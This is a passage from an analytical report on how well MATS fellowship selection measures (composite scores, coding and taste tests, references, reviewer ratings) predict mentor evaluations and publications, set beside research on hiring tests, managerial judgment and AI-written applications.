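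The taste score predicted which test-takers the streams would rank with an AUC of 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69), about the same as the composite's 0.62 (0.56 to 0.69) for the same people. Adding the first part of the test to the composite raised the AUC by 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10). But the streams had asked for the test and mentors saw the results, so some streams presumably used them to choose whom to rank. That makes these figures weaker evidence that the test measures something mentors care about. Mentors' evaluations after three months of work would be a better check, though none of their four scores is for taste.

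Working on a prepared scenario for an hour or two also differs from what mentors usually mean. A fellow may be good at criticising somebody else's written research direction and still spend a month on a question of their own that leads nowhere. If so, the 58 percent figure and the mentors' complaint are both accurate, and a course on evaluating proposals would do little to address the complaint.

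### An engineering test from outside MATS

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream called Megastream, which gives some of its applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that MATS did not help design. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 (−0.17 to 0.26) between the composite and the results of the 87 people who completed the task. The correlations were slightly higher, at 0.15, for CodeSignal (−0.08 to 0.36) and for the software-engineering part of the composite (−0.07 to 0.36).

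We shouldn't expect a high figure for the composite, because software engineering makes up only about a tenth of it. Megastream had also picked the 87 from several hundred applicants, so they probably differed less than applicants in general. The result for the software engineering score is more worrying, because that score, which a language model assigned from people's application materials, should have predicted the result of an engineering test. It may do so, since the interval reaches 0.36, but we can't tell from these data.

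Applicants with higher mathematics scores did worse on the task, if anything. The mathematics score had an AUC of 0.34 (0.23 to 0.46) for predicting who scored above the median on the task, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. MATS made 14 such comparisons, so one or two might look convincing by chance. The result could also come from collider bias, if Megastream sent the task to some people for their mathematics and to others for their engineering.

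Megastream made offers to six of the 87. Those six averaged 31.8 on the task, and the 80 people it rejected after the test averaged 22.2. But other streams ranked about 23 of those 80. A Megastream mentor might remember these 23 as newcomers who weren't good enough at engineering, even though other mentors in the same programme wanted to work with them.

### Predicting how fellows will do

Hiring managers put a lot of trust in references from people they know. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6 percent of the 250 summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the rest. The difference is 12.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 17. Part of this difference arises because many people whom MATS rejected early had given no references. Among Stage 3 applicants on the empirical track, having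 a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.57 (0.53 to 0.61).

The governance organisations that Teichman interviewed wanted people who had worked in government. Streams ranked 12.2 percent of applicants with a referee in government or policy, compared with 8.3 percent of the others. MATS writes that such references "skew negative", but its table shows this difference to be positive. With 147 people in the smaller group, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the effect may be zero.

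It is less clear whether having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicts good work. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. The 32 with such a referee had an average mentor score of 7.65, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. MATS gives no interval for the difference, but judging by the spread of scores in the cohort, it would be roughly −0.2 to 0.8. In a sample of 59 fellows, information about the referee did not improve on predictions from reviewers' scores.

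Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning scored about half a point lower than the others (roughly −1.0 to 0.0), even though streams had tended to favour applicants with such referees. MATS compared several types of referee, so this difference could be due to chance. The first comparison alone doesn't show that connections within AI safety identify better researchers, because a mentor may also think more highly of a fellow whom a colleague recommended, and the score would then partly reflect the recommendation itself.

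MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines several facts about each fellow to predict the average of their mentor's four scores. The share of the variation in those scores that the predictions account for, R², was 0.08 for cohort 7.0, 0.34 for 8.0 and 0.26 for 9.0. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average. MATS writes that application features explain less than 25 percent of the variation in every cohort, but the figures for 8.0 and 9.0 are higher than that.

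However, all three figures are too high because of overfitting. The method chooses the weights that best fit the fellows in the sample, so it also fits coincidences that wouldn't recur. Suppose two of the best fellows in a small cohort happen to have master's degrees. The model will give weight to a master's degree, and its R² will rise even if the degree makes no difference. With 54 random numbers for each of 55 fellows, the method could fit all their scores perfectly.

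If p predictors are pure noise, R² will still average p/(n − 1) in a sample of n people. The standard adjustment is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

For cohort 7.0, the five predictors were the coding score, level of education and three separate counts of topics: those the fellow was familiar with, had applied experience in or was an expert in. The later cohorts also had four scores from reviewers, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

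| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | Expected from noise | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The first model did no better than random numbers would. Nine random predictors would match the third model's 0.26 about one time in ten, but the second model's 0.34 only about three times in a thousand. After the adjustment, all three figures are below 25 percent, so MATS's statement is probably right, though not for the reason it gives. The models would do even worse at predicting new fellows, because their weights include chance errors from the fellows they were fitted to. The sample sizes are also in some doubt, because the MATS summary of these analyses gives 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts.

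The reviewers' scores seem to have contributed most of the useful information. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four scores alone had an R² of 0.16 among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 0.18 among 59 in cohort 9.0, or 0.12 in both after adjustment. Counts of topics that a language model extracted from the same applications reached only 0.05 and 0.06, about what noise would give. The counts were a crude version of the automated scoring MATS later used, so the comparison doesn't show that people judge applications better than language models do. It also isn't clear when reviewers scored cohort 8.0, because MATS says elsewhere that only streams reviewed its applications. If the central reviewers scored them after the programme, they may have known how some fellows had turned out.

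An adjusted R² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. That would help in choosing among hundreds of applicants, but a weak application would still be a poor guide to how a fellow would do. The result also supports a modest version of employers' claims about independence and a research record, since these were two of the four things reviewers scored.

Publications are an outcome that doesn't depend on a mentor's opinion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives these AUCs for predicting which fellows went on to publish:

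| Cohort | Fellows | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.88 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 0.76 | 0.54–0.94 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.56–0.97 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.88 |

MATS calls this a moderate signal and warns that the figures are optimistic, because it tested each model on the same fellows it had used to fit it. The warning should be stronger, because only 13 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had published anything. By a rough calculation, a model fitted to nine random predictors in such a sample would have an average AUC of about 0.75, which is what MATS found. The other three samples are even smaller, so none of the four results is good evidence that applications predict publications. Fellows in cohort 9.0 also had only about six months to publish, which is short for a research paper.

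Reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans did not predict mentors' evaluations or publication well. The intervals for the correlation between plan scores and mentors' evaluations were 0.00 to 0.44 in cohort 7.0 (72 fellows), −0.09 to 0.30 in 8.0 (98 fellows) and −0.15 to 0.27 in 9.0 (86 fellows). The three correlations average 0.13 (0.00 to 0.25). Their fall from 0.23 to 0.06 is well within what chance would produce, although MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* describes them as decreasing. The correlations between plan scores and having published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04, each give or take about 0.2.

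### A noisy yardstick

A test can look useless because the thing it is supposed to predict is badly measured. The reliability of a score is the correlation we would get between two independent measurements of the same people, such as ratings by two mentors who hadn't compared notes. If a test has reliability a and the mentors' scores have reliability b, the observed correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

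With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32. Even if the true correlation between a test and fellows' ability were perfect, the observed correlation would be only 0.63. If the mentors' scores have a reliability of 0.5, no set of predictors should be expected to have a true R² above 0.5, so the adjusted R² of 0.23 for cohort 8.0 would be nearly half the maximum.

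MATS hasn't published the reliability of its mentors' scores, but 0.5 is a plausible, slightly pessimistic guess, given the figure of 0.57 for supervisors' ratings of managers.

Small samples make the problem worse. If the expected correlation is 0.32, a study of 70 fellows will fail to distinguish it from zero about a quarter of the time. If range restriction halves the correlation to 0.16, the study will fail about three-quarters of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 would require around 300 fellows. MATS has mentors' scores for 370, so it could get much more reliable estimates by pooling cohorts that took the same test.

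Noise can't explain everything, though, because it shrinks a correlation towards zero but doesn't normally make a positive one negative. The same correction would raise the upper end of CodeSignal's combined interval only from 0.05 to about 0.09. It would raise the combined correlation for research plans from 0.13 to about 0.2. Correcting for noise therefore does little to support a mentor's claim that good coders make good fellows, and a bit more to support the view that a good plan shows promise.

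The summer 2026 fellowship would be the first chance to compare the composite and the taste test with mentors' later evaluations. In May, MATS had no mentor evaluations for that cohort. The programme was due to finish in August and the next one on 4 December, but neither set of evaluations seems to be public yet. If people who exceeded expectations on the taste test also choose better projects, mentors will have a way to show what they mean by taste. To check this, MATS would have to ask mentors specifically about choosing questions.

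### Applications written by AI

Some application data no longer describe the applicant very well. For summer 2026, MATS banned applicants from using language models anywhere in the application unless a form or test allowed it, and threatened to disqualify anyone who broke the rule. MATS then ran the answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37 percent (35 to 39), had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-generated.

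The true share could be lower, because detectors make mistakes and applicants with more answers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, about 5 percent of honest applicants with five answers would have at least one flagged. The true share could also be higher, if people edited AI drafts enough to avoid detection. Pangram flagged about half of the answers to the technical governance questions but only 7 percent of first writing samples.

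Streams ranked 5.1 percent of the 430 people whose main statement of reasoning Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7 percent of the 1,546 whose statement looked human. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 7. Reviewers may have marked people down for using AI, or weaker applicants may have been more likely to use it. Flagged applicants also had slightly lower composites, so the language model that scored the answers doesn't seem to have favored AI-written ones. But some of these applicants might have scored lower still if they had written the answers themselves.

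*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com from before and after it became common to write them with help from language models. Before, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and the workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

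Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to estimate how hiring would change if written applications gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These changes are simulated, not observed, and MATS has more information than these employers did because it also uses tests and references. But an organisation that relied mainly on written answers could hire weaker candidates and conclude that newcomers had got worse.

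Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced a tool in April 2023 that wrote cover letters with one click. Across more than 5 million letters, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs on the site, and the correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, but warn that the shift may favour established workers over new ones.

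*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly.

AI safety organisations already trust shared work and personal endorsements more than other evidence. If AI makes written applications less informative, organisations have good reason to rely even more on shared work and endorsements, and more newcomers will hear that they lack a track record, even if their skills haven't changed. A newcomer who could once have stood out with a thoughtful application would then need a reference or a finished project.

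Work tests can help such people, but AI is weakening those too. The 24 applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI on the taste test scored as well on average as those who exceeded expectations. But undetected cheating probably doesn't explain why 58 percent of applicants met the bar. Excluding the 24, 62 percent met it, and if another 24 had cheated undetected and passed, 59 percent of the honest applicants would still have met it.

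Anthropic's experience as an employer suggests the problem will grow. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), it tells applicants to do take-home tests without AI unless it says otherwise. One exception is a test for engineers who make AI models run faster. Candidates have to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume explains that he let candidates use AI because they would use it in the job. Claude Opus 4 then beat most of them within the time limit. By early 2026 Hume had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could match the best, so he had to redesign the test again.

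Hume writes that the original test was especially useful for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and their test results gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. That is encouraging for newcomers, but Hume gives only examples and doesn't report a correlation between scores and later performance. Anthropic also can't see how the people it rejected would have done.

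The new version consists of unusual programming puzzles, which Hume chose because Claude had trouble with them. It resembles the job less than the old one did. He reports that early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work. Recent graduates have little past work to compare their scores with, so Anthropic will have to wait and see how they do in the job.

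## How does managers' judgment compare with tests in other kinds of hiring?

MATS's largest single comparison of coding scores with mentors' ratings covered only 71 fellows. Studies of other jobs cover thousands of employees, so they can show whether tests normally predict so little and whether managers usually predict better.

### Which methods predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they later do the job. For more than 20 years, the standard figures came from a summary that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett's team re-analysed the evidence in 2022 and mostly got lower figures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the two sets of estimates:

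| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Low end of the 2022 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The last column shows how much depends on the setting. In about one setting in ten, the method's validity would be below this figure.

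A structured interview asks every candidate the same job-related questions. With a validity of 0.42, it would pick the better of two candidates about 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for an unstructured interview. Work samples, which are much the same as work tests, had the highest validity figure in 1998 but now rank behind structured interviews, job knowledge tests and one type of questionnaire about candidates' backgrounds.

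Years of experience barely predicted how well people did the job. That supports the hiring managers who told BlueDot they would accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career. But most studies of hiring methods cover people who already have the job, so this result doesn't show that a complete beginner would do as well as those people.

The new estimates are lower mainly because of how earlier reviewers had corrected for range restriction. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hired. In a concurrent study, it tests its current staff, whom it hired in some other way. According to Sackett and colleagues, range restriction can be severe in predictive studies but is usually small in concurrent ones. Earlier reviewers had calculated the correction from predictive studies, because only those show how widely applicants' scores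 vary, and then applied it to all the studies, about 80 percent of which were concurrent.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.25 with performance in both predictive and concurrent studies. In the predictive studies, applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as those of the people hired, so the standard correction raises the correlation to 0.36. In the concurrent studies, the ratio is only 1.05, and the correction raises it to 0.26. If 80 percent of the studies are concurrent, the average corrected correlation should be 0.28, but a reviewer who applies the larger correction to every study will report 0.36.

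Sackett's team recommended leaving concurrent studies uncorrected unless there was a sound basis for estimating range restriction. In reply, Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions under which range restriction in concurrent studies can be large. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be, for example if an employer hired no more than 10 percent of applicants, using something that correlated above 0.70 with the test, but they find it implausible that the average study was like this. Critics also doubt that the two kinds of study differ much in range restriction. If the critics are right, some of the true figures lie between the 1998 and 2022 columns, especially for cognitive ability.

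This dispute matters less for MATS, which has its applicants' scores and doesn't have to borrow a correction from other studies.

Sackett and colleagues also corrected for noise in performance ratings, generally assuming a reliability of 0.60. Without that correction, the validity would be about 0.33 for structured interviews and 0.26 for work samples. These figures are fairer to compare with MATS's raw correlations. MATS reviewers' scores for applications correlated with mentors' later ratings at roughly 0.35, which looks normal by comparison, though it comes from two small cohorts.

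The coding test looks unusual. The upper end of the interval for its combined correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.05, while the figure for work samples would still be 0.13 even if range restriction halved it. One likely reason is that a general programming test covers only part of a research fellow's work, whereas the methods near the top of the table are mostly designed around a particular job.

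### When managers overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants. The firms employed low-skilled service workers in jobs similar to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. The test was an online questionnaire about applicants' technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to situations at work, and an algorithm scored each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the colour but could still hire whomever they preferred.

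The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it, controlling for the place and month of hiring. Their data covered nearly 266,000 hires. People hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. The median stay among workers who had left was 99 days, and a 25 percent increase on that is about 25 days.

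Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often each manager overruled the test by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red one over a green or yellow one. On average, managers did this 22 percent as often as they could have. Managers who overruled the test one standard deviation more often than average made hires who stayed about 6 percent less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so most should have made the best hires.

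The firms' records didn't include job offers, so some green applicants who seemed to have been passed over may have turned down an offer. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as there were hires. They also compared reds whom managers had hired with greens from the same group whom managers first passed over and then hired in a later month. The greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer.

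This is good evidence that many managers overruled the test too often. It doesn't show that they should never have overruled it, because every firm let managers do so and there was no firm that banned it to compare with. A manager who overrules the test in one case out of 50, after learning something important about an applicant, may still improve on it.

These firms paid for weeks of training, and one worker in six left within about a month, so it made sense to track how long people stayed. But a person can stay a long time and do mediocre work. Hoffman and colleagues also had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Managers who overruled the test more often did not get noticeably more productive workers, so they weren't trading longer stays for higher output. The test helped firms find people who would stay, but it had no clear effect on output.

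In alignment, length of stay would be a worse measure. Fellowships last a fixed time. A researcher who leaves an organisation after a year to found another may have been its best hire, while one who stays for five years may do so because they have no other job offers.

### Combining the same information

Managers might overrule a test because they have extra information, or because they make poor use of the information everyone has. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gathers studies that help to separate these explanations. In each study, experts combined information about candidates in their heads, and a formula combined the same information arithmetically. The experts often had additional information too, but the formula almost never used any that they lacked.

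For job performance, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, and the experts' had 0.28. Kuncel and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 50 percent. The gap looks more modest in a choice between two candidates, where a formula would pick the better one about 65 percent of the time and an expert about 59 percent.

Overfitting gave some of the formulas an unfair advantage. With the strictest adjustment for it, the formulas' average correlation with job performance falls from 0.44 to 0.40. For promotions, the same adjustment removes the formulas' advantage over judgment, leaving both at 0.36. The evidence is also thin for a meta-analysis, with nine samples and fewer than 1,400 people for job performance.

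*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared formulas with human judgment across studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, but they were substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Kuncel and colleagues think the main problem is inconsistency. An expert may weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and the interview heavily for the next. Such changes are sometimes justified but usually add error. If an expert's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the formula's predictions and otherwise varied at random, the expert's validity would be 0.64 times the formula's validity of 0.44, or 0.28. Inconsistency of that size could explain the whole gap between expert and formula. A formula that copies an expert's average weights typically predicts better than the expert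 does.

Extra information can make judgment less accurate. In grade-prediction experiments by Dana and colleagues, each student predicted two people's grades from background facts such as earlier results, but interviewed only one of them. The interviews made the predictions worse. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that irrelevant details weaken the effect of good evidence. Yet people trusted interviews so much that they preferred one with random answers to none.

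These were students without experience of hiring, and earlier grades predict later ones unusually well. Alignment has no comparable predictor that an interview might lead managers to underweight. A conversation about a newcomer's past project may be the best information a small organisation can get, particularly if every candidate is asked the same questions.

### What recruiters expected of AI interviewers

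*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested professional recruiters' beliefs about their own work. The researchers worked with a company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview along with a language and reasoning test, and made all the hiring decisions.

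After the experiment, 173 of the company's recruiters predicted how applicants interviewed by AI had done compared with the others. The results below leave out the group that had a choice.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Recruiters who expected AI to be lower / equal / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 36% / 49% / 15% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 48% / 39% / 13% |

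Only about one recruiter in seven predicted the direction of either result. The forecasts about retention may have been better than they look, though. Of the applicants who started work, 82 percent in each group were still there a month later. If the recruiters were thinking of those people, the 39 percent who expected no difference were right. The AI group had an advantage because its applicants got more offers and more of those who accepted an offer started work.

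Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics on the company's list, compared with a quarter of the human-led ones. Recruiters ended many more interviews early because an applicant failed some requirement. They also gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves.

Experience didn't correct the recruiters' expectations, even though 98 of the 173 had evaluated applicants in the experiment. But the difference in offers was only about one percentage point, and even the busiest recruiters could hardly have noticed it. The core group handled around 1,500 applications each, so the standard error of the difference between one recruiter's two groups would be about 1.9 points. "No difference" was a reasonable guess from what they had seen. Those who expected the AI to do worse had little evidence for it, and may have disliked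 the idea of a machine taking over part of their job.

A longer record would help detect larger effects, but mentors in alignment have far fewer cases. Suppose a mentor compares ten fellows who attended a bootcamp with ten who didn't, and about half of all fellows do well. The standard error of the difference in success rates is then 22 percentage points, so the mentor could easily see a big difference even if the bootcamp had no effect.

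In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, but the company had no role in the analysis. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the results come from a single recruitment provider and mostly entry-level jobs. They don't support leaving hiring decisions to AI. Some applicants refused to talk to the AI, and it had technical problems in 7 percent of cases.

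### How far the results apply to alignment

The call-centre and data-entry studies are large because thousands of people do nearly the same job. An alignment organisation hires too few people to repeat them. It would need test scores and performance ratings for about 115 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, the raw figure for work samples. At four hires a year, collecting that data would take almost 30 years.

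The job would also have changed by then. Kuncel and colleagues reply to such objections that jobs are more stable than people think, and that a formula still works fairly well when the ideal weights shift, provided none of them changes from positive to negative. That is convincing for managers, whose work has looked similar for decades, but less convincing for a team that told MATS that AI had completely changed the way the team worked in three years. If AI takes over most programming, the ideal weight on coding speed could fall to almost zero.

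Research performance is also harder to score, because it has no measure as clear as a call centre's count of calls. Noisy ratings make both tests and managers' judgment seem to predict performance less well than they actually do.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private knowledge may be more valuable in skilled and complex work. They cite research by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information to that from CVs and other quantitative measures. Judging research taste is much more like reviewing a proposal than hiring for a call centre. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes than a mentor does.

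Job knowledge tests and work samples suit candidates who already have the relevant skills. A fellowship that teaches alignment to physicists needs to predict how fast they will learn, and a test of what they can do on the first day may predict that poorly. Sackett and colleagues could not tell from the literature whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates.

The finding that people apply their own standards inconsistently is the most likely to carry over to alignment research. Studies have found this in universities as well as workplaces, and nothing about alignment research seems likely to make mentors more consistent. The exact correlations are much less likely to carry over.

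### Ranking people and describing a group

All this research is about predicting which individuals will do well. When mentors say that newcomers lack research taste, they are describing a group, and someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

Suppose a mentor's ratings of newcomers' taste correlate at only 0.28 with their real taste because of random error. If the mentor rates 100 randomly chosen newcomers, most of the error cancels out, and the average rating will usually be within 0.4 standard deviations of the true average. Now suppose another mentor rates every newcomer exactly one standard deviation too low. These ratings would correlate perfectly with real taste, giving a validity of 1, but their average would be a full standard deviation too low however many newcomers the mentor rated.

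The results of Kuncel and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence against mentors' general complaints than they first appear. If expert judgment is flawed mainly because it is inconsistent, much of the error should disappear when a mentor averages over many people. Averaging won't correct a standard that is too strict or the effect of having met only filtered applicants. Correlations between ratings and performance don't reveal an overly strict standard, because they stay the same if every rating drops by the same amount.

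Even a test of research taste with high validity wouldn't solve this problem by itself. As with MATS's taste test, the share of newcomers who pass would depend on where the pass mark was set. Researchers would also have to test a representative sample of newcomers, and none of these studies did anything like that.

The studies bear indirectly on complaints that newcomers lack a skill they need, because a manager who says this is also predicting that people with the skill will do better. Hoffman's managers presumably had reasons for preferring some yellow applicants to green ones, but on average they made worse hires when they acted on those reasons. Similarly, an alignment manager might be right that few newcomers have published papers but wrong that this makes them worse researchers.

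### What managers know when there is no test

An organisation hiring its first specialist in a new research area has no validated test, so it can use a manager's judgment, credentials or a lottery. Even unstructured interviews, with a validity of 0.19, have done better on average than a lottery or counting years of experience.

Managers also know what the job involves. Sackett and colleagues attribute the success of structured interviews and work samples partly to analysing the job carefully beforehand. If new staff at an organisation spend half their week checking experiments that an AI agent has run, a hiring manager will know this, but a general test company probably won't. The manager can turn that knowledge into a two-hour exercise and score everyone's answers the same way.

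A small organisation can use a formula without data to fit one. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from earlier research or from experts, preferably several. Four managers could each decide how much coding, taste and communication should count, average their answers and apply the result to every candidate. This uses what they know about the job but stops them from changing the weights from one candidate to the next. If they want to make an exception, they can write down why and check later whether it was justified.

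Managers who have watched someone work for months have evidence about that person that an interviewer doesn't have. Open Philanthropy usually needed about two months of a trial to feel it had a good idea of a person's fit. The accuracy of such impressions depends on whether the work offers regular cues and quick feedback, the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe. Alignment research meets these conditions only for some tasks.

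For rare and highly complex jobs, Kuncel and colleagues propose that experts make specific predictions that others can check. A mentor might write in the second week, "She will need a new research question from me before the end of the programme," and give it a probability of 70 percent. One prediction proves very little, but if 20 mentors each made five a year, the field would have 100 to check after the first year, without waiting for any one organisation to hire that many people.
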